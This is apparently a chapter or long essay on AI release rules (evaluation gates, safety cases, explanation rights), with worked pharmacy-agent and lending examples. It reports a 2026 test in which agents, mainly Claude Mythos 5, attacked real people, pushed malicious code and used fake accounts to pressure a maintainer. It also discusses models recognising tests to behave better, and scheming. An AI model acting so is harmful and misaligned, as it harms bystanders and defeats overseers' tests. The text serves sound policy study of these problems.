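Suppose the pharmacy agent completes 3,000 trial repairs without one harmful change. If its true rate of harmful changes were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%.$$

The hospital group can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than that. But at 10,000 changes a year, a rate of 0.1 per cent means ten harmful ones, so an agent with a perfect score could still be quite dangerous.

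Even this assumes that the trials resemble real use. The group probably took them from old bug reports, whose solutions it knows. Next year the agent may get a report about a drug that didn't exist when the group wrote the trials, or a report from someone trying to trick it. More trials of the old kind would produce a smaller number but wouldn't solve either problem. The group would have to explain why it thinks the trials cover what matters, and that explanation is the beginning of a safety case.

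Tests for dangerous abilities have the opposite weakness, because a model can fail a task that it could do with better prompting or more attempts. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and found that it had left basic techniques out of some evaluations, such as taking the best of several attempts. It thought the resulting risk was low, but a developer that tests half-heartedly will find fewer dangerous abilities, so a gate needs someone other than the developer to decide how thorough the testing must be.

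The other main weakness is that models can recognise tests. Suppose a model realises that it is being tested in a share $a$ of the trials. It does harm at a rate $q$ in those trials and at a rate $p$ everywhere else, including in real use. The test will then show a rate of

$$r = (1-a)\,p + a\,q.$$

If the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, $q$ is zero. With a true rate of 1 per cent, the measured rate is then 0.1 per cent if $a = 0.9$ and 0.9 per cent if $a = 0.1$. The second figure is close enough for most purposes. OpenAI found signs of recognition in nearly a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's replayed coding tasks. The true share could be higher, because models' chains of thought leave out other things that affect their answers and may not mention that the model recognised a test.

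In July 2026, a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, went wrong in a way that shows how hard test results are to interpret. AISI asked AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity challenge. It deliberately left their internet access on and switched off some safety filters. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in ten of the challenge's 122 runs, which used several models, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

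Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Claude Mythos 5, in 43 runs, which leaves one in the other 79 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

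The institute then replayed the scenario in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

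Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, and their output more often stated that they were being tested. Anthropic's training may have improved, or the newer models may have been better at detecting tests and behaved well because of it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. In either case, the newer models would pass a release test that counted only attacks.

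Researchers could compare the runs in which a newer model mentioned a test with those in which it didn't. If it attacked rarely in both, better training would look like a more likely explanation, although a model can notice a test without mentioning it. They could also try to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether the attacks return. The gate would then depend on a finding about the model's workings, though it was supposed to make such findings unnecessary.

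The belief that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 seems to have attacked partly because it had convinced itself that nobody real would suffer. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such results as important evidence of failure, even if a developer objects that the model would have behaved well had it known the truth. Their advice is sound, because the people Mythos 5 attacked in July were real.

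### How a safety case works

Britain requires the operators of nuclear sites to have safety cases, and in the 1990s it made railway companies write them too. The armed forces use them for aircraft. In each field, the operator, who knows the equipment best, has to show that it is safe, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument. This approach suits dangerous equipment that is too unusual for a standard set of tests.

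A safety case contains a claim, an argument, evidence, and a statement of the setting in which they apply. For the pharmacy agent, the main claim could be that its changes will cause no more than about one wrong dose in ten years. The agent will make 100,000 changes in that time, so the chance of a wrong dose has to be about 1 in 100,000 for each change. To show this by testing alone, the hospital group would need roughly 300,000 clean trials. The argument therefore breaks the claim into parts that are easier to support:

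$$P(\text{wrong dose}) = P(\text{bad change}) \times P(\text{checks miss it} \mid \text{bad change})$$

The 3,000 clean trials support a figure of 1 in 1,000 for the first part. If the pharmacy's own checks miss one bad change in 100, the two rates multiply to 1 in 100,000 and the claim holds.

A regulator should question the second figure. Suppose the group measured it by planting mistakes of the kind that human programmers make. The agent can read the code for the automated checks and keeps revising its repair until they pass, so its remaining mistakes will tend to be ones the checks can't detect. The checks might miss 50 per cent of them. The risk would then be fifty times higher, or about five wrong doses a year, with the same test results. The regulator found the problem by asking why the two pieces of evidence should combine as the group had assumed, a question that an evaluation gate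 would not have required anyone to ask.

All these figures apply only to one version of the agent, with particular permissions, in these hospitals. If the developer replaces the underlying model or the group gives the agent access to another system, someone has to check the argument again.

Researchers began to adapt this method to advanced AI in 2024. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues propose that developers first define the AI system, its setting and the outcomes they consider unacceptable. A developer could then argue that the system can't cause those outcomes or, if it can, that it can be trusted not to. For very advanced systems, the developer might eventually rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible.

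*Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues, appeared later that year and explained how companies and governments could use such arguments in their decisions. A safety case applies only within a stated scope, so a regulator can approve a narrow use and refuse a broader one. The hospital group might get permission to use the agent on appointment screens but not on anything that prints a dose.

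The UK institute has worked on both main arguments. In 2024, its researchers and others published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The developer lists the ways the model could contribute to serious attacks, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and explains why a model that fails the tasks couldn't contribute to real attacks in those ways. The template is an evaluation gate with its reasoning written out, so a reader can dispute each step. The argument gets weaker as models improve, and a developer can't use it for a model that succeeds at the tasks.

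A 2025 sketch from the institute addressed the harder argument, that a capable model is honest enough to trust. It assumed that developers train the model by having copies of it debate each other. The developers would have to show that the model has learned to debate well, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the model will stay honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate occasional errors. The sketch did not claim that any existing model met these conditions. It was useful mainly for identifying what researchers still had to establish.

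Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same form as a safety case. Its section on misaligned models makes eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Four lines of argument support the second of these claims, including experience with earlier models and the company's assessment of the current ones. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, such as that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. An outsider can see which claim each piece of evidence is meant to support, which is hard to see from a list of benchmark scores.

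In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. The essay appeared on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours slowing AI down. Westover expects safety cases to be confusing and controversial, and auditors under commercial pressure to accept weak ones. Companies would then carry on as before, but with the auditors' approval. Westover also warns that regulators could favour some companies over others, because there is no agreement on what makes a good safety case.

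If no good argument exists and the rule is working, the model stays off the market. Westover's objection is a prediction that auditors won't enforce the rule. That is plausible, particularly where the company chooses and pays the auditor, but a weak auditor would ruin the other two procedures as well.

A related difficulty would remain even with strict auditors. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases* observes that it may be much easier to have an 80 per cent chance of safety than to be very confident of it. The main worry is that a model might be scheming, which means hiding aims of its own and behaving well until it has an opportunity to act on them. Suppose a regulator thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a model is not scheming, and wants to be 99 per cent sure. The rule for updating on evidence is

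$$\frac{P(\text{honest}\mid E)}{P(\text{scheming}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{scheming})} \times \frac{P(E\mid\text{honest})}{P(E\mid\text{scheming})}.$$

The odds have to rise from 4:1 to 99:1, so the evidence $E$ must be about 25 times more likely if the model is honest than if it is scheming. Good behaviour in tests isn't strong enough evidence, because a competent schemer would behave well too. Evidence about the model's internal workings might be, if the schemer couldn't fake it. But the developer would first have to establish how often its methods miss a real schemer, which nobody knows.

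### Where the description comes in

Every safety case starts with a description, because its argument has to be about a particular system in a particular setting. For the pharmacy agent, the description must give the version that is running, what it can read and change, and who reviews its work. These details are the agent's role and inputs under a description requirement, and a safety case is worthless if they are wrong.

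A safety case has to explain the agent's reasoning only where the argument depends on it. If the group claims that the agent has no access to dosing software, the main evidence is the agent's permissions, and the case doesn't need to explain its reasoning. If the group claims that the agent would never hide a bad repair, the group needs evidence about how the agent behaves when nobody is checking. Interpretability findings could provide some of that evidence even if they didn't fully explain how the agent makes repairs.

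Releasing a system based on tests also requires a description of it, although people notice this less. A test result applies only to the system tested. If the trials used an agent without internet access and the hospital's version has it, the trials tested a different system from the one the hospital uses.

### Where the three procedures disagree

To satisfy a description requirement, the hospital group could use its own records to describe the agent's role. The agent writes and installs the changes, and staff read one in twenty beforehand. With good logs, the group could also list what the agent read for each repair. It could report experiments on the agent's reasoning but, as with any large language model, it could not give the complete reason for a repair. The agent would pass a lenient version of the requirement and fail a strict one, and neither result would depend on how many patients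 it harms.

The agent passes the evaluation gate if the standard is 3,000 clean trials. If release required a safety case, the agent would probably not be approved for dose labels until the group had better evidence about its checks, but it might well be approved for appointment screens.

The procedures can lead to more sharply different results. Suppose the group already has an older program that installs the newest version of every software component each night without trying it first. Anyone can understand this program completely, so it meets even the strictest description requirement. But it would eventually break the pharmacy software, so it should fail a decent test, and no one could honestly write a safety case for it. A manager who read the description might well switch the program off, but the requirement doesn't oblige anyone to.

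Now suppose that the agent has made two million changes in similar hospitals without causing a wrong dose. By the same calculation as before, the group can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 1.5 in a million, or one wrong dose in 67 years at this group's pace. A strict description requirement would still bar the agent, which would leave patients worse off if human programmers make more mistakes. An evaluation gate would allow it. A safety case could too, if the group showed that its hospitals resemble the others and that the record belongs to the version it is buying. If the developer replaces the underlying model every few months, most of those changes came from earlier models, so the record is much weaker evidence about the current one.

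A third disagreement arises when a safety case rests on a false description. Suppose the group argues that the agent can't affect doses because it has no permission to edit the dosing program, and the list of permissions confirms this. But the dosing program takes its unit conversions from a shared file that the agent is allowed to edit, so the conclusion is wrong even though each step of the argument follows from the one before. An auditor who checked the description by trying to change a dose from the agent's account could find the mistake in an afternoon. Trial repairs would reveal it only if the test copy of the software included the shared file and one of the repairs happened to involve that file.

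Safety cases have failed in practice too. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the case was full of errors and that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The writers of the Nimrod case had started from the conclusion that the aircraft was safe and treated the rest as paperwork, and any developer with a model ready to sell risks doing the same.

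The table assumes that each procedure can stop a release.

| | What it demands | Who has to prove what | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description requirement | A true account of the system's role, inputs and reasoning | The developer or deployer must show that the account is true, but not that the system is safe | It admits dangerous systems that people understand, and a strict version excludes useful ones that they don't |
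| Evaluation gate | Specified results in specified tests | The developer must get the results, and the tester must have chosen tests that would reveal a danger | Real use differs from the tests, or the model recognises them |
| Safety case | A convincing argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use and setting | The developer must show that the system is safe, and unresolved doubt counts against release | The argument rests on a false description or a weak step, and the reviewer accepts it |

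## Whether unexplainable systems should decide about people

A strict description requirement would keep some accurate systems out of use, so its supporters have to say why that is worth the cost. Their best argument for decisions about individual people doesn't depend on accuracy:

1. An organisation that makes a serious decision about someone owes that person reasons they can contest or act on.
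2. If nobody can truthfully describe how a system reaches its results, the organisation cannot get such reasons from it.
3. Nothing else, including proof that the system is usually right, can take the place of those reasons.
4. So the organisation should not let such a system make serious decisions about people.

Anyone who accepts the first three statements has to accept the fourth, but all three have serious opponents.

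### Whether organisations owe people reasons

In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, Josef K. is prosecuted and executed without ever learning the charge. Because he doesn't know the rules, he can't defend himself and couldn't have stayed out of trouble. Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that opaque algorithms and bureaucracies put ordinary people in a broadly similar position.

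Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, lacks what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to have a say in the rules, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. People need this most in institutions they can't realistically avoid. Vredenburgh includes private institutions that distribute things people need, so lenders would probably qualify. A loan applicant who doesn't know what counted against her can't sensibly prepare to apply again.

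Opponents reply that a lender owes an applicant an accurate and fair decision, and that giving reasons matters only if it helps produce one. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases an explanation would be unnecessary, impossible to obtain or a poor way to get what people want from it. They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a right to one.

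Even if few applicants are refused by mistake, nobody can identify them beforehand. An applicant refused because of a stranger's missed payment doesn't know about the mistake until the lender tells her the reason. The lender has to give reasons to everyone it refuses in order to reach her.

A hint about the reason for a decision is often not enough for someone to challenge it. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 that involved personality tests. Every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal employment commission. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and wouldn't know how to interpret a "red" score.

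Cordasco and Véliz raise a different objection, that self-advocacy can't support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness and trust can support narrower duties. An explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and they can check it. But in some decisions the criteria aren't known in advance, and whoever decides has to discover them along the way. A theatre director may be unable to say beforehand, or prove afterwards, what made one audition better than another. Forcing the director to choose only on grounds that everyone can check would probably produce worse casting. This argument is convincing for auditions but less so for loans, because the lender knows what it wants to predict and simpler models often predict it about as well as complex ones.

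Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think people have a right to a justification rather than an explanation. An explanation gives the reasons that actually produced a decision, while a justification gives good reasons for it, whatever produced it. In their example, an algorithm places a patient, Tom, low in the queue for a kidney, and he needs to know whether his place is defensible, given how ill everyone is, how likely each transplant is to succeed and whether race played any part. They compare this with an appeal court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge wrote down and doesn't ask what actually led the judge to the decision.

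Another of their examples weakens their case. They imagine a queue algorithm that uses all the right factors but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show, correctly, that people can understand a system without trusting it. But if nobody understood this algorithm, the rule about cars would probably stay in place, since few people would think to test for it. The hospital could send Tom a plausible justification based on medical need even though he had lost his place because of his car. A justification has to cover the factors the system actually used, so the hospital needs at least part of the explanation before it can write one.

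Vredenburgh argues that people should get a high-level description of the rules, the reasons for those rules, and free help from experts, but not necessarily the full workings of each decision. In Australia, an algorithm looking for overpaid welfare benefits assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year, so it sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct their notices without knowing how the algorithm had handled their own case.

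Anyone can state that rule in a sentence, but to explain neural networks, Vredenburgh relies on simpler models that approximate them, and considers such explanations possible and easy to produce. This is too optimistic, because the approximations often disagree and can be false, and by Vredenburgh's own account a false explanation is useless or harmful. Vredenburgh also allows that explanations may fail. If the stakes are high and a decision harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, the right to explanation rules out opaque procedures that leave them no chance to learn how to meet the rules.

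### Whether human deciders are any easier to explain

A loan officer may dislike an applicant within seconds, write "short credit history" on the form and sincerely believe that was the reason. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) collects evidence that much human decision-making is like this. Hostile publicity affects judges about as much as it affects jurors. Judges who have already settled on a fair outcome may look for a precedent to support it, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was telling the truth. Zerilli and colleagues therefore accuse the Lords committee of a double standard, because it would require machines in law, medicine and finance to give explanations that people in those fields can't provide.

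They do support a right to explanation, but only at the level of everyday reasons. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, nobody asks what her neurons were doing. A car insurer could similarly list the factors that raised or lowered a driver's price, or tell the driver that driving less at night would have qualified her for the cheapest rate.

People are opaque, which is a good reason to distrust what loan officers write on forms, but this doesn't settle how strict the standard should be. It could just as well mean that lenders should check their officers' reasons more carefully. American credit law already requires accurate reasons whether a person or a model made the decision.

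An explanation in everyday terms also has to be true of the system. *Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) describes an image network that relies on a combination of pixel colours, multiplied and divided together, that matches no concept people have, so any explanation of its answer in ordinary words would be partly invented.

The lender's network is easier to explain because its inputs are facts such as missed payments. The lender can truthfully tell the applicant that her estimate would have been 9 per cent without the missed payment, and she can act on that. So the claim that opaque systems can't supply reasons is too strong for this network. But she still can't learn the network's general rule, which she would need to argue that it gives missed payments too much weight.

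Günther and Kasirzadeh argue for holding machines to a stricter standard than people, using the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. An automatic system pushed the nose down because one sensor misreported the plane's angle. In everyday terms, the system "believed" that the nose was too high, but that description doesn't help anyone prevent the next crash. Investigators needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor. Engineers can examine and change a machine far more easily than a human brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh hold engineers more responsible for what the machine does and expect them to disclose more.

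This is a good argument for disclosing whatever the design can reveal, but it doesn't justify banning unexplainable systems from deciding about people. People wrote the aircraft's rules and could read them after the crash. The lender's network consists mostly of a million weights, and publishing them would do little to help the applicant, just as a scan of the loan officer's brain would do little.

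In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill gives a better reason for treating machines differently from people. People's hidden mental processes are much alike, and everyone has long experience of how they go wrong, whereas AI systems differ from each other, change quickly and fail in unfamiliar ways. Hill is partly concerned with advanced AI that might destroy humanity, but also warns that AI could discriminate in new ways that are harder to spot.

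In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) describes how Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. Human drivers hardly ever make that mistake, so few testers would have looked for it. Similarly, lenders know to watch for loan officers who favour well-dressed applicants, but they don't know which mistakes to watch for in a new neural network.

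Hill's argument weakens as people gain experience with a system. After five years of using and regularly auditing a network that has not been updated, a lender may know its faults better than those of a loan officer hired last month. The argument therefore supports strict rules for new systems and major updates more than it supports a permanent ban.

Zerilli and colleagues would accept a double standard only if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. Regulators could then reasonably demand more from machines than from any human. But that is also when keeping a machine out of use would do the most harm.

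### Whether a good record can replace a reason

Doctors have recommended paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often works this way, and that choosing explainable systems over more accurate ones can harm patients by leaving their diseases undiagnosed. Babic and colleagues add that people trust drugs because of clinical trials and the agencies that judge them, and that few patients know or care about the mechanism.

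Maya Krishnan reached a similar conclusion in *Against Interpretability* (2020), which Buijsman summarises. She argues that a process can justify people's beliefs if it is reliable enough, even if they can't see how it works. Comparing a system's results for different groups can reveal discrimination even if no one can explain how the system produced them. Officials can also combine their own judgement with the system's output if they know which features it used.

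Krishnan is largely right about discrimination, which auditors can often find by looking at many decisions. Her argument about the list of features is weaker. Buijsman cites several experiments in which such lists did little or nothing to improve people's decisions.

The comparison with drugs works well for decisions to treat someone, but badly for decisions to refuse them care. A trial shows that a drug helps a group of patients on average. If a hospital refuses a patient care and tells her that its system is right 95 per cent of the time, she still doesn't know whether it is wrong about her. Trial evidence can support a proper reason for the refusal, such as "this drug doesn't help people with your kidney function", but that reason includes a fact about her, her kidney function, which she can dispute.

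Even perfect estimates wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose the lender's network gives each of 100 applicants a 12 per cent chance of defaulting, and exactly 12 of them would default. If the lender refuses all 100, it turns away 88 people who would have repaid. It may have sound commercial reasons for its cut-off, but none of the 88 can tell from the network's accuracy whether the lender assessed her file correctly.

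A system's track record also offers the least evidence about the people who most need reasons, those it refuses. Someone who takes paracetamol soon notices whether the headache has gone, but the lender doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it measures its accuracy mainly on the people it approved. It could find out by lending to a random sample of those it would normally refuse, but few lenders would want to pay for that.

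### What people do with a system's results

An accurate system does not always make its users' decisions more accurate. In one experiment that Buijsman describes, people first judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and were right 55.5 per cent of the time. They then saw the answers of an AI system that was right 86 per cent of the time, and could change their own. Their final answers were right 53.9 per cent of the time, because they usually kept their original answer when the system disagreed.

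People can also rely on a system too much. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with the help of AI. Those whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they made less effort. Buijsman concludes that even someone who cares only about outcomes should want explanations, since officials could use them to tell when a system is wrong.

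Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested that hope in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states and gave them descriptions of up to nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

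The clinicians saw predictions from an ordinary AI model for some patients and deliberately biased predictions for others, such as ones with a strong tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also got an explanation with each prediction, a heat map showing which areas of the X-ray had influenced the model. If the map highlighted something irrelevant, they had a reason to ignore the prediction.

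| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 73.0% |
| Ordinary model | 2.9 points higher |
| Ordinary model with explanations | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased model with explanations | 9.1 points lower |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost because of the biased model, and even that gain could be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit is also possible.

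Heat maps are poor explanations, and Buijsman cites a few studies in which explanations designed to make checking easier reduced over-reliance. A warning that "this model diagnoses pneumonia in nearly everyone over 80" might have worked much better than a heat map. But someone would have to find this pattern by testing the model on many patients, which doesn't require explaining any single result.

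The experiment weakens the case for a rule that relies on officials to catch errors by reading explanations. It is less relevant to reasons given to the person affected, because the applicant knows whether she missed a payment, has a strong motive to check, and has only one file to read.

### What a bar would have cost in breast screening

Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish randomised trial in *The Lancet* in January 2026. About 106,000 women had breast screening with either AI support or the usual two radiologists. The AI marked suspicious areas and scored each scan for risk, so that most scans went to only one radiologist. Radiologists using AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms.

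For every 1,000 women with cancer, that is 67 more whose cancer showed up at screening. The Lords committee's rule, read literally, would have kept the system out of use until it could fully explain its scores. Radiologists would also have gone without the 44 per cent cut in reading work reported in the trial's interim results. The British health department had systems like this in mind when it resisted the rule in 2018.

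The loss to women's health is less certain than these numbers suggest, because screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused harm. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better guide to what screening missed. They were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The argument from reasons is unusually weak here. Nobody is refusing the woman anything she asked for. If the radiologist suspects cancer, further tests will show whether she has it, and her doctor can explain the results. If her scan looks clear, she mainly wants the reading to be correct, and a radiologist working without AI couldn't tell her much more than "I saw nothing suspicious".

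A woman whose cancer was missed after the AI sent her scan to a single radiologist has a stronger complaint. The hospital could tell her the score, the cut-off and how often women with low scores turn out to have cancer, but not why her scan scored low. The lack of an explanation is a loss to her, but withdrawing the system for her sake would be hard to justify, because other women would then have their cancers found later.

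### Rules short of a ban

A refused loan and a breast scan call for different treatment, and several rules between a ban and no restriction would allow it.

Lawmakers could let opaque systems advise but not decide, though this may achieve little. In Jabbour's study, clinicians made every diagnosis themselves, and the biased model still lowered their accuracy. Buijsman suggests giving AI a different job from the person's. One system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, proposes possible diagnoses and further tests without predicting whether the patient has it. The doctor can then explain the diagnosis entirely from the test results. In another Swedish screening study, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, and either could send a woman for follow-up. The AI couldn't influence the radiologist because the radiologist didn't see its answer first.

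A right to a human decision would help more people if they didn't have to ask for it. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose AI system automatically pays straightforward claims. Employees assess all other claims without AI help and pay a sizeable share of them. An employee therefore makes every refusal and can give the reasons for it. Nobody needs to contest the AI system's decisions, since it only approves claims.

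The lender could do the same. Suppose it has 100,000 applicants a year and the network would refuse 30,000 of them. At twenty minutes a file, reviewing those refusals would take 10,000 hours, the work of about six full-time officers. The officers would presumably approve some people who then default, which would add to the cost. They must not see the network's estimate, and they should also get some files that the network would have approved, so that they don't learn to treat every file as a likely refusal.

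Under Rudin's proposal, a lender would avoid this problem by using an interpretable model whenever one performs about as well as an unexplainable one. How close the two must be in accuracy should depend on who bears the loss, since a slightly less accurate credit model loses the lender money, while a slightly less accurate cancer test harms patients' health.

The standard should also be higher for refusals than for benefits. Vredenburgh is more willing to accept rough explanations when an institution hands out benefits than when it imposes harms or denies entitlements. American law similarly requires reasons for every refusal of credit, but an employer has to justify its hiring methods only when there is evidence of discrimination. The insurer distinguishes between two results of the same decision, which is easier to apply because nobody has to decide whether a loan is a benefit or an entitlement.

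Either version needs exceptions. A loan that someone can't repay may hurt them more than a refusal. And when supply is fixed, as in a kidney queue, moving one patient up moves another down, so a hospital can't send only the disappointed patients to a human reviewer. It should rank all patients by a published formula that they can check. If one part of the formula, such as the chance that a transplant will succeed, comes from an opaque model, a patient should be able to have a doctor estimate it independently.

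## Whether poorly understood frontier models should be held back

With frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, people worry less about reasons owed to one applicant than about large-scale harm that the developer didn't foresee. One model may answer millions of people a day or run as thousands of copies at once, so a single flaw can do damage in many places before anyone notices it. The argument for holding such models back is:

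1. Tests only sample a model's behaviour.
2. A capable model may behave differently outside the tests and do great harm.
3. Only knowledge of how the model works could rule this out.
4. Nobody should deploy a model while they can't rule out great harm from it.
5. Developers lack this knowledge of frontier models, so they shouldn't deploy them.

Few people dispute that tests only sample a model's behavior, and there is good evidence that models can fail badly outside them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the US Senate an example in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023). Programs for the board game Go were rated more than 1,000 points above the best human, yet an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play. More recently, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a British cybersecurity test.

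By limiting what a model can reach, a developer can rule out some harms without knowing how the model works. A model without a network connection can't break into a hospital's computers. But customers want frontier models largely for work that needs such access, and a model can cause some harms through text alone, such as by giving instructions for making a weapon.

Requiring developers to rule out great harm is too strict. Nobody can rule out that a new airliner will crash, and aviation regulators accept a risk that is small enough. A more reasonable requirement would be for developers to show that the risk of great harm is small, though it is unclear whether anyone can show this for a model they don't understand.

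### Russell's answer to "it's too hard"

Russell told senators that nuclear power, aviation, medicines and even sandwiches all follow one principle: the provider must show that its product meets set safety criteria before selling it. He thinks AI developers can't do this, and that this is their problem. "If that's not possible, so be it," he wrote. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI Regulation* (2023) reproduces his spoken statement, in which he predicted that developers would call it too hard to prevent harmful behaviour and responded, "This is no excuse."

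Russell explained the argument more fully in an interview with Bello (2024), in *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1*. He said companies find it hard to guarantee what their models won't do because they don't know how the models work. A drug company in that position would have to come back when it had the evidence. Russell imagines a history of aviation in which people breed giant birds that can carry a hundred passengers before engineers build an aircraft. After 30 years and hundreds of billions of dollars, the breeders apply for a licence, but the birds still eat passengers or drop them in the ocean. The regulator would refuse, regardless of the money already spent.

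Russell argues that developers should have to prove their systems safe, and that they should do so with mathematical guarantees rather than testing, like the calculations engineers make before anyone takes the lift to the 63rd floor. One can accept the first claim without the second. Drug regulators require manufacturers to prove safety but accept clinical trials as evidence, even if nobody knows how the drug works. Trials are weaker evidence for AI, however, because some models, unlike drugs, can recognise when they are being tested.

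Russell concedes that nobody can yet write a criterion that would exclude only the systems that threaten humanity's survival. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he therefore proposes that developers prove a system won't do certain obviously unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, revealing classified information or defaming real people. He calls these conditions necessary but not sufficient.

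Taken literally, this requirement would have kept every large language model off the market, because no one can prove that such a model will never write something defamatory. Russell seems willing to accept that. Holding models back is a drastic way to prevent defamation, which courts can deal with afterwards, but it is more reasonable for a model that could shut down a power grid.

Russell also supports a milder rule. According to FedScoop, he told the senators that companies whose systems break the rules should have to recall them until they can show that it won't happen again. This would give companies a strong incentive to understand their systems or redesign them. Because a recall comes after the harm, it is adequate only for harms that society can withstand once.

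His position would mean giving up less if AI that people can verify were coming soon. In 2024 he guessed that language models would level off and that researchers would have to find other designs anyway. Language models have kept improving, so waiting for a verifiable design now means giving up more than he expected.

### Amodei's "basically unacceptable"

Dario Amodei, who runs a company that sells the systems Russell would keep off the market, partly agreed with Russell in April 2025. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argues that developers can't rule out dangerous behaviour because they can't see what would cause it. This also makes the danger hard to prove, since a deceptive model would try to appear honest. Amodei compares questioning such a model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Developers also learn of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards,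 only when someone finds one that works.

Amodei thought AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He was very concerned about deploying such systems without better interpretability, and considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". His position is narrower than Russell's. It covers only very powerful systems, and a developer that understands a small part of its model could reply that it isn't *totally* ignorant.

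He nevertheless opposed making interpretability a legal requirement at that stage. He hoped for something like a brain scan for AI that would have a high chance of detecting many faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Nobody could perform one yet, so it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. He proposed more research and requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability before release. He also wanted to restrict chip exports to China so that democracies could build a lead of a year or two and use part of it to get interpretability ready.

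Amodei bet that a reliable check-up would exist within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, but thought powerful systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Companies could therefore spend years doing what he called unacceptable, and nothing he proposed would stop them. He was sceptical that any slowdown was possible and compared fighting the market to stopping a freight train with your toe. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

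Amodei also says in the 2025 essay that developers should treat interpretability as a hidden test. If they train a model until its internal readings look good, it may learn to produce good readings without becoming any safer. A law that made release depend on the readings would encourage developers to train on them, so it would also have to prohibit that. It would need to limit repeated scanning and adjustment too, because each round reveals a little of the test.

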